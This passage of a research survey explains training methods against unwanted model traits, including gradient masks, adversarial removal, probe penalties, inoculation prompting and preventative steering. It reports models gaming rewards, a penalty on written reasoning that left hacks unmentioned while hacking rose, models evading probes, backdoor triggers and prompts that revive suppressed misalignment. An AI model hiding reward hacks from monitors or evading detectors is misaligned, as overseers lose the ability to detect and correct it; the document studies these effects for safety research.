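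The method uses input gradients. An input gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes as one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. The developer writes a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

cross-entropy + λ₁·Σ ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ log p_nk )² + λ₂·Σ θ²,

where x_nd is the value of the input, p_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k, the inner sum runs over the classes, and θ stands for the weights. The first term rewards right answers, the second penalizes sensitivity to masked inputs, and the third is ordinary weight decay.

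In the earlier linear example, the gradient of the output with respect to the shortcut's input is its weight, w₁. Masking that input therefore gives the same kind of penalty on w₁², and the model would again rely on the unmonitored copy instead. In a deep network, no single weight corresponds to an input, but the gradient still measures the combined effect of every path from that input to the output.

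Ross and colleagues also considered encouraging large gradients on the inputs that should matter. They decided against it because a confident network often has small gradients even on relevant inputs, and because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the obvious target for the gradient on an irrelevant input is zero.

They tested the penalty on small networks. In one test, they added a gray square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers masked the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

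Another test combined measurements of flowers and tumors in a single table, so that either could predict the label. An ordinary network was right 92% of the time, but removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered this to 81%. Networks trained with those measurements masked did almost equally well with and without them.

### What the ban costs

The third test used tiny color images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary networks learned the corner rule every time. With the corners masked, networks learned the top-row rule instead, although they used a mixture of both at intermediate penalties.

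The switch required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks were enough. A developer therefore may not have to mark the unwanted cue in every example, as long as marked examples appear regularly during training.

The masks also changed how much data the networks needed. Without a mask, they needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy. With everything except the corners masked, they needed fewer than 100. That mask encourages the corner rule by ruling out every alternative. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since four colors allow only 4 ways for the corners to match but 24 ways for three pixels to differ. Banning the solution that a network finds easiest can therefore increase the amount of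 training data it needs, even when the ban succeeds.

The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. Developers normally pick such settings by testing on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, the network that uses it most may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

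### Banning each explanation in turn

Sometimes a developer suspects a shortcut but doesn't know what it is. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a search that needs no mask from a human:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. For each example, mark the inputs whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Add those inputs to the mask and train another network.
4. Repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

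On the color images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, which could use neither, did no better than chance. On the digits, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained without gray squares, although nobody had marked the squares. After several more rounds, however, the networks sometimes started using the squares again. The procedure also separated the flower measurements from the tumor measurements. On online posts about atheism and Christianity, each network relied on different words, and accuracy on new posts was unstable.

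The procedure bans whatever the previous network used, so if the first network finds the desired solution, the second has to find a worse one. The procedure produces a set of candidates, and an expert who understands the task must then choose among them.

### When a ban on an input works

In the successful tests with human masks, the researchers knew the unwanted cue, marked all of it, and left the network something else to learn. The ban can fail if any of these conditions isn't met. If a mask covered only half of each gray square, the network could still get the shade from the other half. When every usable rule was banned, as with the third network on the color images, the network could only guess.

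A ban also can't specify that a model should use a feature differently, which is what the developer wants in the asthma example. Masking asthma would stop the hospital model from treating it as protective, but would not teach the model that asthma is dangerous. Other inputs, such as a list of medications, might also reveal which patients have asthma.

Penalties on input gradients have technical limits as well. The gradients measure only the effect of small changes, so a network can have a small gradient and still respond to a large change. With two classes, the gradient that the penalty squares is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the network's score (its log-odds), where p is the probability of one class. The penalty is therefore zero at p = ½, where a small change in the input could change the predicted class. Masks are also hard to write when single inputs mean little to a person, as with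 the numbers that represent a word.

But inputs have one great advantage as targets, because training can't change them. The gray square stays in the pixels the developer marked, no matter how the network changes. Activations have no fixed meaning, because training determines what each one represents.

### Removing an attribute from a representation

Developers have often tried to remove information from activations by adversarial training. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict an unwanted attribute from the main network's activations, and train the main network to make the adversary fail. Both learn at once:

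- The adversary minimizes L_adv, its own prediction loss.
- The main network minimizes L_task − λ·L_adv.

A layer between the main network and the adversary passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ going backward. A single backward pass therefore trains the adversary to find the attribute and the main network to hide it. Unlike a frozen probe, the adversary keeps learning as the activations change, so it might still detect the attribute when the main network encodes it differently.

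*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on Twitter messages. The networks predicted either whether a message was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The unwanted attributes were the writer's race, gender and age. Earlier researchers had inferred the race labels from location and wording, so those labels partly measure dialect. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

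During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50%, as if the attribute had disappeared. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the main network and trained a new classifier on its activations. This classifier had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it could still recover every attribute:

| Main task and attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
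|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the racial information from the sentiment network but only 16% of the information about gender, measured by how far the new classifier's accuracy exceeded 50%. On messages that neither network had seen, the new classifier recovered race from the sentiment network 59.7% of the time, more than on the original data.

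Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, stronger penalties and groups of up to ten adversaries. With five adversaries, the recovery of race from the sentiment network fell to 54.8%, but no method removed all the unwanted information, and none was best for every attribute. Strengthening the adversarial training also made it unstable, and with ten adversaries the network could not learn the main task. In data where race and sentiment were correlated, making the adversary larger increased the amount of recoverable information.

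A new classifier could recover the attributes even from the training messages. This is evidence against overfitting, in which the main network learns to hide the attribute only for those messages. Rare words probably explain part of what remained. Messages whose race label the new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words, and the network may have seen these too few times for training to remove their association with one group.

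The remaining information doesn't prove that the main network used the attribute in its decisions. In the earlier digit test, an extra loss made each digit readable from the activations, but the network still failed to use the digits properly. The result is mainly a warning about measurement. An adversary's low score shows only that this adversary can't find the attribute at that moment, so Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

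### Training against a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) applied the same kind of check to a modern language model, to see whether probes could still detect toxic writing after training had used probes to reduce it. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, without safety training and asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions.

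Each probe was a linear classifier that read the activations at layer 20, averaged over the response, and estimated the probability that the response was toxic. Wehner and Fritz trained each probe on 500 responses that a separate text classifier had labeled.

The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses. For each of 10,000 comments, the original model wrote five responses. The probe's lowest-scoring response became the preferred one and its highest-scoring response became the rejected one. Training then minimized

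−log σ( β·[log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)] ),

where r is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β was 0.1. This makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so it combines encouragement with prohibition.

The second use was a true penalty. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments, as a developer might when training on unfiltered text from the web, and minimized

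L + λ·p,

where L is the usual loss for predicting text and p is the toxicity probability from a frozen probe. Here the gradient passes through the probe into the model, so training can lower the penalty by changing the activations directly.

To measure detection, Wehner and Fritz used the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Besides the probes used in training, they tested held-out probes, which they had trained on the original model and set aside, and new probes that they trained on the finished model:

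| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO with 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
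| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. DPO reduced this substantially with either kind of label. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it. Each rate comes from 100 test comments and one training run, so the penalty's apparent benefit amounts to only three responses. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, some penalized models were as toxic as a model trained without a penalty, and the least toxic gave toxic responses 32% of the time.

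The old probes still detected toxicity well after both kinds of training. The penalty slightly lowered the AUC of the probes used in training, which Wehner and Fritz interpret as partial evasion of those probes. They also believe the penalty mostly lowered all scores while leaving toxic responses above harmless ones. If so, a developer could recover much of the accuracy by lowering the warning threshold. New probes did at least as well as the held-out ones after the penalty, so a developer who can retrain probes gains little by setting extra ones aside.

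Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO kept the probes accurate because the model had to preserve the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that they scored all the responses on the original model before training began. The model therefore could not gain anything by changing its activations, much as with the frozen copy that Goodfire used to reward corrections. Scoring in advance doesn't explain why the probes did worse after DPO with the text classifier, since those responses were also scored before training. Some of that gap could be chance, because each method was run only once.

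It is also unclear whether DPO removed the computation behind toxic responses or whether the model still represents toxicity as before but writes something else. Toxicity is easy to recognize from text, so a developer has little need for probes to reduce it. Probes would be more valuable against deception, but good results on toxicity may not carry over. In other experiments that Wehner and Fritz review, models trained against a detector have sometimes learned to evade it.

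### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. It is tempting to penalize reasoning that mentions cheating, since it seems to reveal the model's bad solution.

Google studied a penalty of this kind in its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, a language model discussed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). To estimate how training affected the model's reasoning, Google analyzed a small existing run that had applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning. No production model came from this run. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes the analysis in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

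Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because hacks earn reward, so training can make them more common even without a penalty on the reasoning.

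The penalty also made the model's reasoning less useful for detecting hacks. Almost nine in ten hacks were mentioned in the reasoning before the penalty had taken effect, and fewer than two in three were mentioned afterwards. Google could detect this change only because it could also recognize hacks from the solutions themselves. Elazar and Goldberg needed a separately trained classifier for the same reason.

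### Training on wrong answers alone

These results might suggest that developers should avoid negative signals altogether. But in the experiments on the MATH benchmark described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that penalties on a model's wrong answers alone worked about as well as rewards for its right ones, and better when the model had many tries. The same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed this pattern on problems from two mathematics competitions too:

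| Test | Before training | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 1 try | 6.1% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| AIME 2025, 256 tries | 46.7% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| AMC23, 1 try | 41.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% |
| AMC23, 256 tries | 100% | 92.5% | 100% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the penalized model's gain with 256 tries is two problems. The loss from rewards alone is better established because it appeared on all three tests.

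The difference was clearer in a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long period of reasoning. With reasoning, it solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first try. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the reasoning mode switched off. Training with penalties alone raised its score to 94.0%, while training with rewards alone brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, and penalizing wrong answers was enough to bring it out.

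The gradient helps explain this. If a token in a wrong answer has probability p, the penalty pushes its score down in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The penalty therefore hardly affects the many ordinary words in a wrong answer to which the model assigns a probability near 1. It is also slow to correct mistakes the model makes with very high confidence.

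Penalties also stop once the model no longer gives wrong answers to a problem. Rewards for right answers continue, and they make the answers the model already gives most often even more likely, at the expense of other correct approaches. This probably explains why the rewarded model gained less from extra tries.

Penalties alone worked at first, but performance declined noticeably after several hundred updates. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by adding rewards for right answers at a tenth of the normal strength. The combination scored 76.6% on MATH with one try and 96.7% with 256, so a small amount of encouragement stabilized training without losing much variety. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well. Penalties would help less with a model that has few good alternatives to its wrong answers.

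### Wrong answers and warning signs

A verified wrong answer is different from a sign of a bad mechanism, such as a phrase in the reasoning or a high score from a probe. The rate at which a developer sees bad behavior accompanied by its sign is

P(sign and bad) = P(sign | bad) · P(bad).

The developer wants to reduce P(bad), but a penalty on the sign can also fall because P(sign | bad) falls. In Google's run, the share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the 26% increase in suspicious features reflects an equal increase in hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Mentioned hacks would then have fallen from 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a 10% drop, even though total hacks had risen.

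When the penalty is for answers verified to be wrong, the penalized sign is the bad behavior itself. As long as the check is correct, P(sign | bad) stays at 1 throughout training, so training can reduce the penalty only by making wrong answers less frequent.

Failing a check can be stronger evidence than passing one, because a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, while one that passes may have faults the test doesn't cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method for this situation. The method penalizes answers that fail a check and treats those that pass as unlabeled, since some may be wrong. It also scales each update by the share of answers to the same problem that passed. When no perfect check was available, a model trained this way could solve a larger share of coding, logic and math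 problems within several tries than one trained with other methods.

However, penalizing wrong answers can't distinguish between solutions that both give right answers in training. Every network in the bracket task classified the training strings almost perfectly, so such a penalty would have had almost no effect on whether a network learned Nested or Equal-Count. Reward hacking is even harder to penalize this way, because a hack succeeds by getting the check to accept a bad answer. Developers are therefore most tempted to penalize warning signs when they have no verified errors to penalize.

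Developers can sometimes create data on which a shortcut causes errors. In Ross and colleagues' test images, each gray square had a random shade, so a network that relied on the squares misclassified many of the images. If a developer trained on images like these, the ordinary loss would penalize the shortcut for those errors, without a mask or a probe.

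## Supplying an unwanted trait during training so the weights need not learn it

A penalty on an unwanted trait does not change the training data, which keep pushing the model toward that trait. Developers can instead remove that push by supplying the trait from outside the weights during training, then no longer supplying it when the model is in use. Inoculation prompting supplies the trait with an instruction, and preventative steering supplies it by adding a vector to the activations.

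### How inoculation prompting works

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. The method has four steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Put it in front of every training example, leaving the answers unchanged.
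3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

On other kinds of questions, the resulting model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. A model trained with an instruction about capitals instead answered in Spanish, in ordinary lower-case text. However, the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, which did not happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

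The method also reduces reliance on shortcuts. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower rating. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

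In another test, Qwen2-7B was trained only on programs that cheated by returning exactly the value the visible test expected. With two of the four instructions that asked for such cheating, the trained model still wrote more correct programs than before training. It had presumably learned from the cheats how to follow the format and write valid code.

In inoculation prompting, the instruction affects only how much the weights must change to produce Spanish answers, so the method is neither encouragement nor prohibition as defined earlier. It adds no term to the loss and scores Spanish answers the same way as before. It doesn't reward English answers either, and the training data contain none.

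### How preventative steering works

Preventative steering does the same with a concept direction. The developer collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Call the resulting direction v. During fine-tuning, a chosen layer's activations h become

h + m·v,

where m sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described the technique as a variant of inoculation prompting.

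Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's direction, pushing the model toward the trait, and does so only during training. The more familiar inference-time steering subtracts the direction while the model is in use. Concept ablation fine-tuning, unlike preventative steering, removes the direction instead of adding it.

Adding the vector already makes the trait likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it elsewhere than when a developer projects the pirate directions out of the gradient.

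### The odds of a trait before and after training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain both methods with a standard result about training with a reward and a KL penalty. A policy is the model's probability distribution over responses. If π₀ is the policy before training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best possible policy is

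π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Fine-tuning on fixed examples has no explicit reward, but the data imply one. If the data make a kind of response six times as likely relative to the others, the implied factor is 6.

Suppose the model shows a trait 10% of the time, so the odds are 1:9, and the data call for odds of 6:9, or 40%. Ordinary training has to learn a sixfold update. If an instruction raises the odds to 6:9 by itself, the model already fits the data and nothing remains to be learned. Without the instruction, the odds are 1:9 again. If the instruction raises the odds only to 3:9, training learns a twofold update, and the odds without the instruction end at 2:9:

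| Odds with the training instruction | Update left to learn | Odds without the instruction | Rate of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:9 (no effect) | ×6 | 6:9 | 40% |
| 3:9 | ×2 | 2:9 | 18% |
| 6:9 | None | 1:9 | 10% |
| 12:9 | ×½ | 0.5:9 | 5% |
| 0.5:9 | ×12 | 12:9 | 57% |

The last two rows are less obvious. If an instruction elicits more of the trait than the data show, training pushes the trait below its original rate. An instruction that suppresses the trait has the opposite effect, because the model must learn a larger update to fit the same data. For example, telling a model "never speak Spanish" while training it on Spanish should strengthen its tendency to speak Spanish.

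The same table applies to preventative steering. Bhalla and colleagues approximate an instruction and a steering vector as each adding to the trait's log odds. The instruction acts as evidence that the trait is relevant, while the vector raises the trait's probability before the model processes any evidence. Either could raise the odds from 1:9 to 6:9.

In theory, a penalty can achieve the same result. Reward shaping subtracts λ·s(y) from the reward, where s(y) scores how strongly a response shows the trait. If the penalty divides the odds by exactly six, it cancels the whole update and the rate stays at 10%. But if the score depends on the trained model's own activations, the model can learn to evade it. An instruction that already accounts for the trait avoids this problem because there is no penalty to lower.

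### Whether the update carries over

The table assumes that an update learned with the instruction carries over unchanged when the instruction is removed. If only part of it carries over, the model shows less of the wanted trait. Suppose the odds of capitals also start at 1:9, training with the instruction raises them to 6:9, and the Spanish instruction itself doesn't affect them. If only half of the update carries over, measured in log odds, the odds without the instruction rise by a factor of √6 instead of 6, and the model uses capitals 21% of the time instead of 40%.

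Wichers and colleagues wrote down a similar model, with ratings of the trait in place of odds:

change without the instruction = k × change with the instruction.

If k is 1, the full change from training carries over when the instruction is removed. Measured in percentage points, an instruction that raises a trait from 10% to 25% would leave a rate of 25% after training, rather than the 18% calculated from odds, because training adds 15 percentage points both with and without the instruction. A full-strength instruction leaves a rate of 10% on either scale. The results for instructions of intermediate strength therefore depend on the scale, and neither paper shows that odds are the right one.

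To estimate k, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses that combined two traits. They used two combinations, trained on each with two instructions, and rated the results for eight traits, which gave 32 comparisons. The estimates of k were consistently close to 1, though a little lower for the largest changes.

In the same experiment, the method failed when the wanted and unwanted traits tended to occur together. When the training responses were playful and brief, and the instruction during training asked for brevity, the model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness prevented the model from learning either trait, because playful responses tend to be empathetic too and the instruction had supplied both. In the odds example, an instruction that also raised the wanted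 trait from 1:9 to 3:9 would leave it at 18% instead of 40%.

A good instruction should therefore elicit the unwanted trait strongly and the wanted one as little as possible. Developers can check this on the model before fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning with every candidate. In four tests by Wichers and colleagues, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the unwanted trait and how well it worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

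Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In a test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce false agreement, because the model stopped learning only the behavior the instruction named.

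### What the instruction explains

Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To test this, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish by default about as well as a direct request for Spanish, even though it never mentions a language. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and they could not explain why.

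This method may be most useful against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on cheating, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made the models broadly misaligned, although the last contains nothing harmful. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not any flaw in it had no effect.

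The post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a different mechanism, in which the instruction makes a bad act acceptable because a model that cheats on request is only doing as it was told. This explanation fits the coding experiment well but the malicious-assistant instruction less well, because calling the assistant evil doesn't make insecure code any more acceptable.

Tan and colleagues also defended a model against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Half of their 12,000 training examples contained a trigger followed by insecure code. During training, they added an instruction saying that the model was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token. This worked even though the instruction didn't identify the trigger or the poisoned examples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

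Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat can lead the model to explore more ways of cheating, but the method can still help. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The method also seems compatible with at least one earlier intervention, curating pretraining data for alignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found no measurable interference between the two in models with 6.9 billion parameters.

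### Four methods on the same poisoned data

Bhalla and colleagues compared supplying a trait with removing or penalizing it. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public collection of post-training data, and taught the model five traits: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working the word "goblin" into its answers. They trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers poisoned about 5% of the data in each stage, or 87,000 responses and 13,680 pairs.

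During DPO, they tried four ways of preventing the trait:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction asking for the trait |
| Activation steering | Adds the trait's direction to the activations |
| Token filtering | Removes words that a detector links to the trait |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the trait from the reward |

Of the four methods, only reward shaping penalizes the traits. All four could reduce the traits substantially compared with ordinary DPO on the poisoned data. Token filtering was less reliable for traits such as formality, which affect a whole response rather than a few words. The other three, including reward shaping, were more consistent, so this test gives no strong reason to prefer supplying a trait to penalizing it.

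The test was also easy because the researchers knew each trait in advance and had clean examples of it. The directions they extracted separated responses with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.97 to 1.00).

The methods ranked differently on unmodified data. DPO on Dolci makes models use more bold text, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal lines, all of which a program can count. Token filtering and reward shaping came closest to restoring the pre-DPO rates, with little loss of general ability. Most methods also changed formatting they didn't target, because the different kinds tend to appear together and many of the detectors responded to style in general.

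The same data also made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues left inoculation prompting out of their main tests on this problem because it did not improve results consistently, and often did not improve them at all. Reward shaping did best across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse harmless ones.

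They had less success with narrow behaviors, such as flattering users who propose theories in physics. They reported the best method for each of four such behaviors. Each behavior fell on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented web links. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and the data contained few other examples of sycophancy, so removing what DPO taught could not reduce it much.

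### Making a wanted trait stronger

Each of these methods can also be reversed to strengthen a trait, except filtering, which can only block what the model would learn from the data. In reward shaping, the developer adds the trait's score to the reward instead of subtracting it, which can strengthen the trait beyond what the data alone would produce. Bhalla and colleagues used this to make a model more playful. Its playfulness rose steadily with the weight on the extra reward, while its performance on general tests fell roughly linearly.

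In reversed steering, as in the last row of the odds table, the developer steers the model away from a wanted trait during training so that the weights have to learn more of it to compensate. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with refusals by steering on the preferred responses. It worked poorly, and the refusal direction had less effect on the trained model than on the original. They suggest that the data were training the model to comply, so it learned to bypass the steering.

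Steering toward refusal on the rejected responses gave better results. Some of these responses were refusals of harmful requests, and DPO was training the model to avoid such refusals. Making refusal likely from the start gave the model less reason to learn to avoid it, and the refusal direction stayed more usable. Steering therefore avoids conflict with gradient descent when it accounts for what the model would learn from the data, but not when it opposes that learning.

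### What steering costs

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method in a case where the wanted and unwanted lessons are hard to separate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, using 20 question-and-answer conversations for each fact. New facts are hard for a model to distinguish from invented ones, so this training can teach it the facts themselves or teach it to state things it hasn't learned. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model hallucinate more.

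They then increased the steering until hallucinations fell back to their original level:

| Training | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Inference-time steering | 37% |

Preventative steering led to a loss of 14 percentage points, compared with 56 for inference-time steering. It also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while inference-time steering lowered it. One commenter pointed to a less favorable result in the original experiments on preventative steering, where steering cut a model's score for evil behavior from about 90% to about 50% but also lowered its MMLU score from about 58% to about 50%.

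Chen and Arditi also steered a model while training it on clean data, including responses the model had written itself. MMLU scores barely changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, below their levels before training. The odds account predicts this drop, which makes supplying a trait on clean data much like penalizing it. For example, if the odds of the trait are 1:9 in both the model and the data, and steering raises the model's odds to 3:9, the model learns to divide its odds by three. Without steering, the trait's rate then falls from 10% to about 4%.

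Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used inoculation prompts on clean data, although on one dataset the model became worse at following instructions.

### A safety side effect that capability tests miss

MMLU can't show whether steering changes a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked this for the hallucination and sycophancy directions. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed one of the traits and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3. HarmBench, one of their safety tests, measures how often attempts to get harmful help succeed. The results for hallucination were:

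| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering made the models much safer on this test but changed the trait it targeted, hallucination, far less. Most of the change in safety had already occurred at a steering strength of 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so the usual checks would not have detected the effect.

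Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, and steering may have prevented part of that damage. The direction for making things up might also make the model willing to answer anything. If so, steering supplied that willingness during training, so the weights did not have to learn it, much as the instruction to be playful also supplied empathy.

Sycophancy steering changed safety less, and the direction of the change varied by test. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench attack success was unchanged at 48%, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

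Each point in the audit comes from a single run, without confidence intervals. Attack success on Llama fell to a minimum of 14.5% before the strongest setting, then rose again. The weak effect on hallucination may not be typical, because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer per model. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and brought hallucination back to its original level.

### Traits that come back

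After training with inoculation, prompts can often bring the trait out more easily than before, which could not happen if training had left the weights unchanged. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with inoculation still gave misaligned answers under some system prompts, including "You write secure code". Inoculation had made the trait depend on context but had not removed it completely.

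Riché and colleagues searched for such triggers systematically. They used prompts that have something in common with the training instruction but don't ask for the trait:

- Negations, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant."
- Prompts with the same sentence structure but different content
- Harmless remarks that share a keyword, such as "evil"
- Roles from the subject of the training data, such as an adviser in a sports shop

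All four kinds could bring back traits that inoculation prompting had suppressed. This is a problem for the simple odds account, in which the same update applies in every context. The model had evidently learned some of the trait and tied it to features of the instruction. A test without a system prompt would therefore overstate how much of the trait is gone.

Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave when asked, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more with harmful requests unrelated to the training data. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

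Longer training may weaken the protection too. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in two of their settings and suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. Mixing in ordinary instruction-following data might prevent this.

### Steering compared with prompting

A 2026 comparison tested preventative steering and inoculation prompting on false agreement in math, two datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and mixtures of languages. Preventative steering matched or beat inoculation prompting in most of the tests. The training instruction usually brought back less of the trait after steering, and steering could handle requests that are hard to express in words. When the training answers were half Spanish and half French, subtracting the Spanish direction during training greatly increased the model's use of French, but instructions not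 to speak French did not.

The evidence on emergent misalignment is weaker. The tests used only eight questions, and without either method the models gave misaligned answers just 1.4% of the time on one dataset and 2.6% on the other. Both methods brought these rates to zero. A commenter objected that asking the same eight questions many times still gives only eight independent data points. An average of 1.4% could come from a single question that draws misaligned answers 11% of the time. The commenter added that in the original research on emergent misalignment, the rate fell by about two thirds when the researchers moved from these eight questions to a new set.

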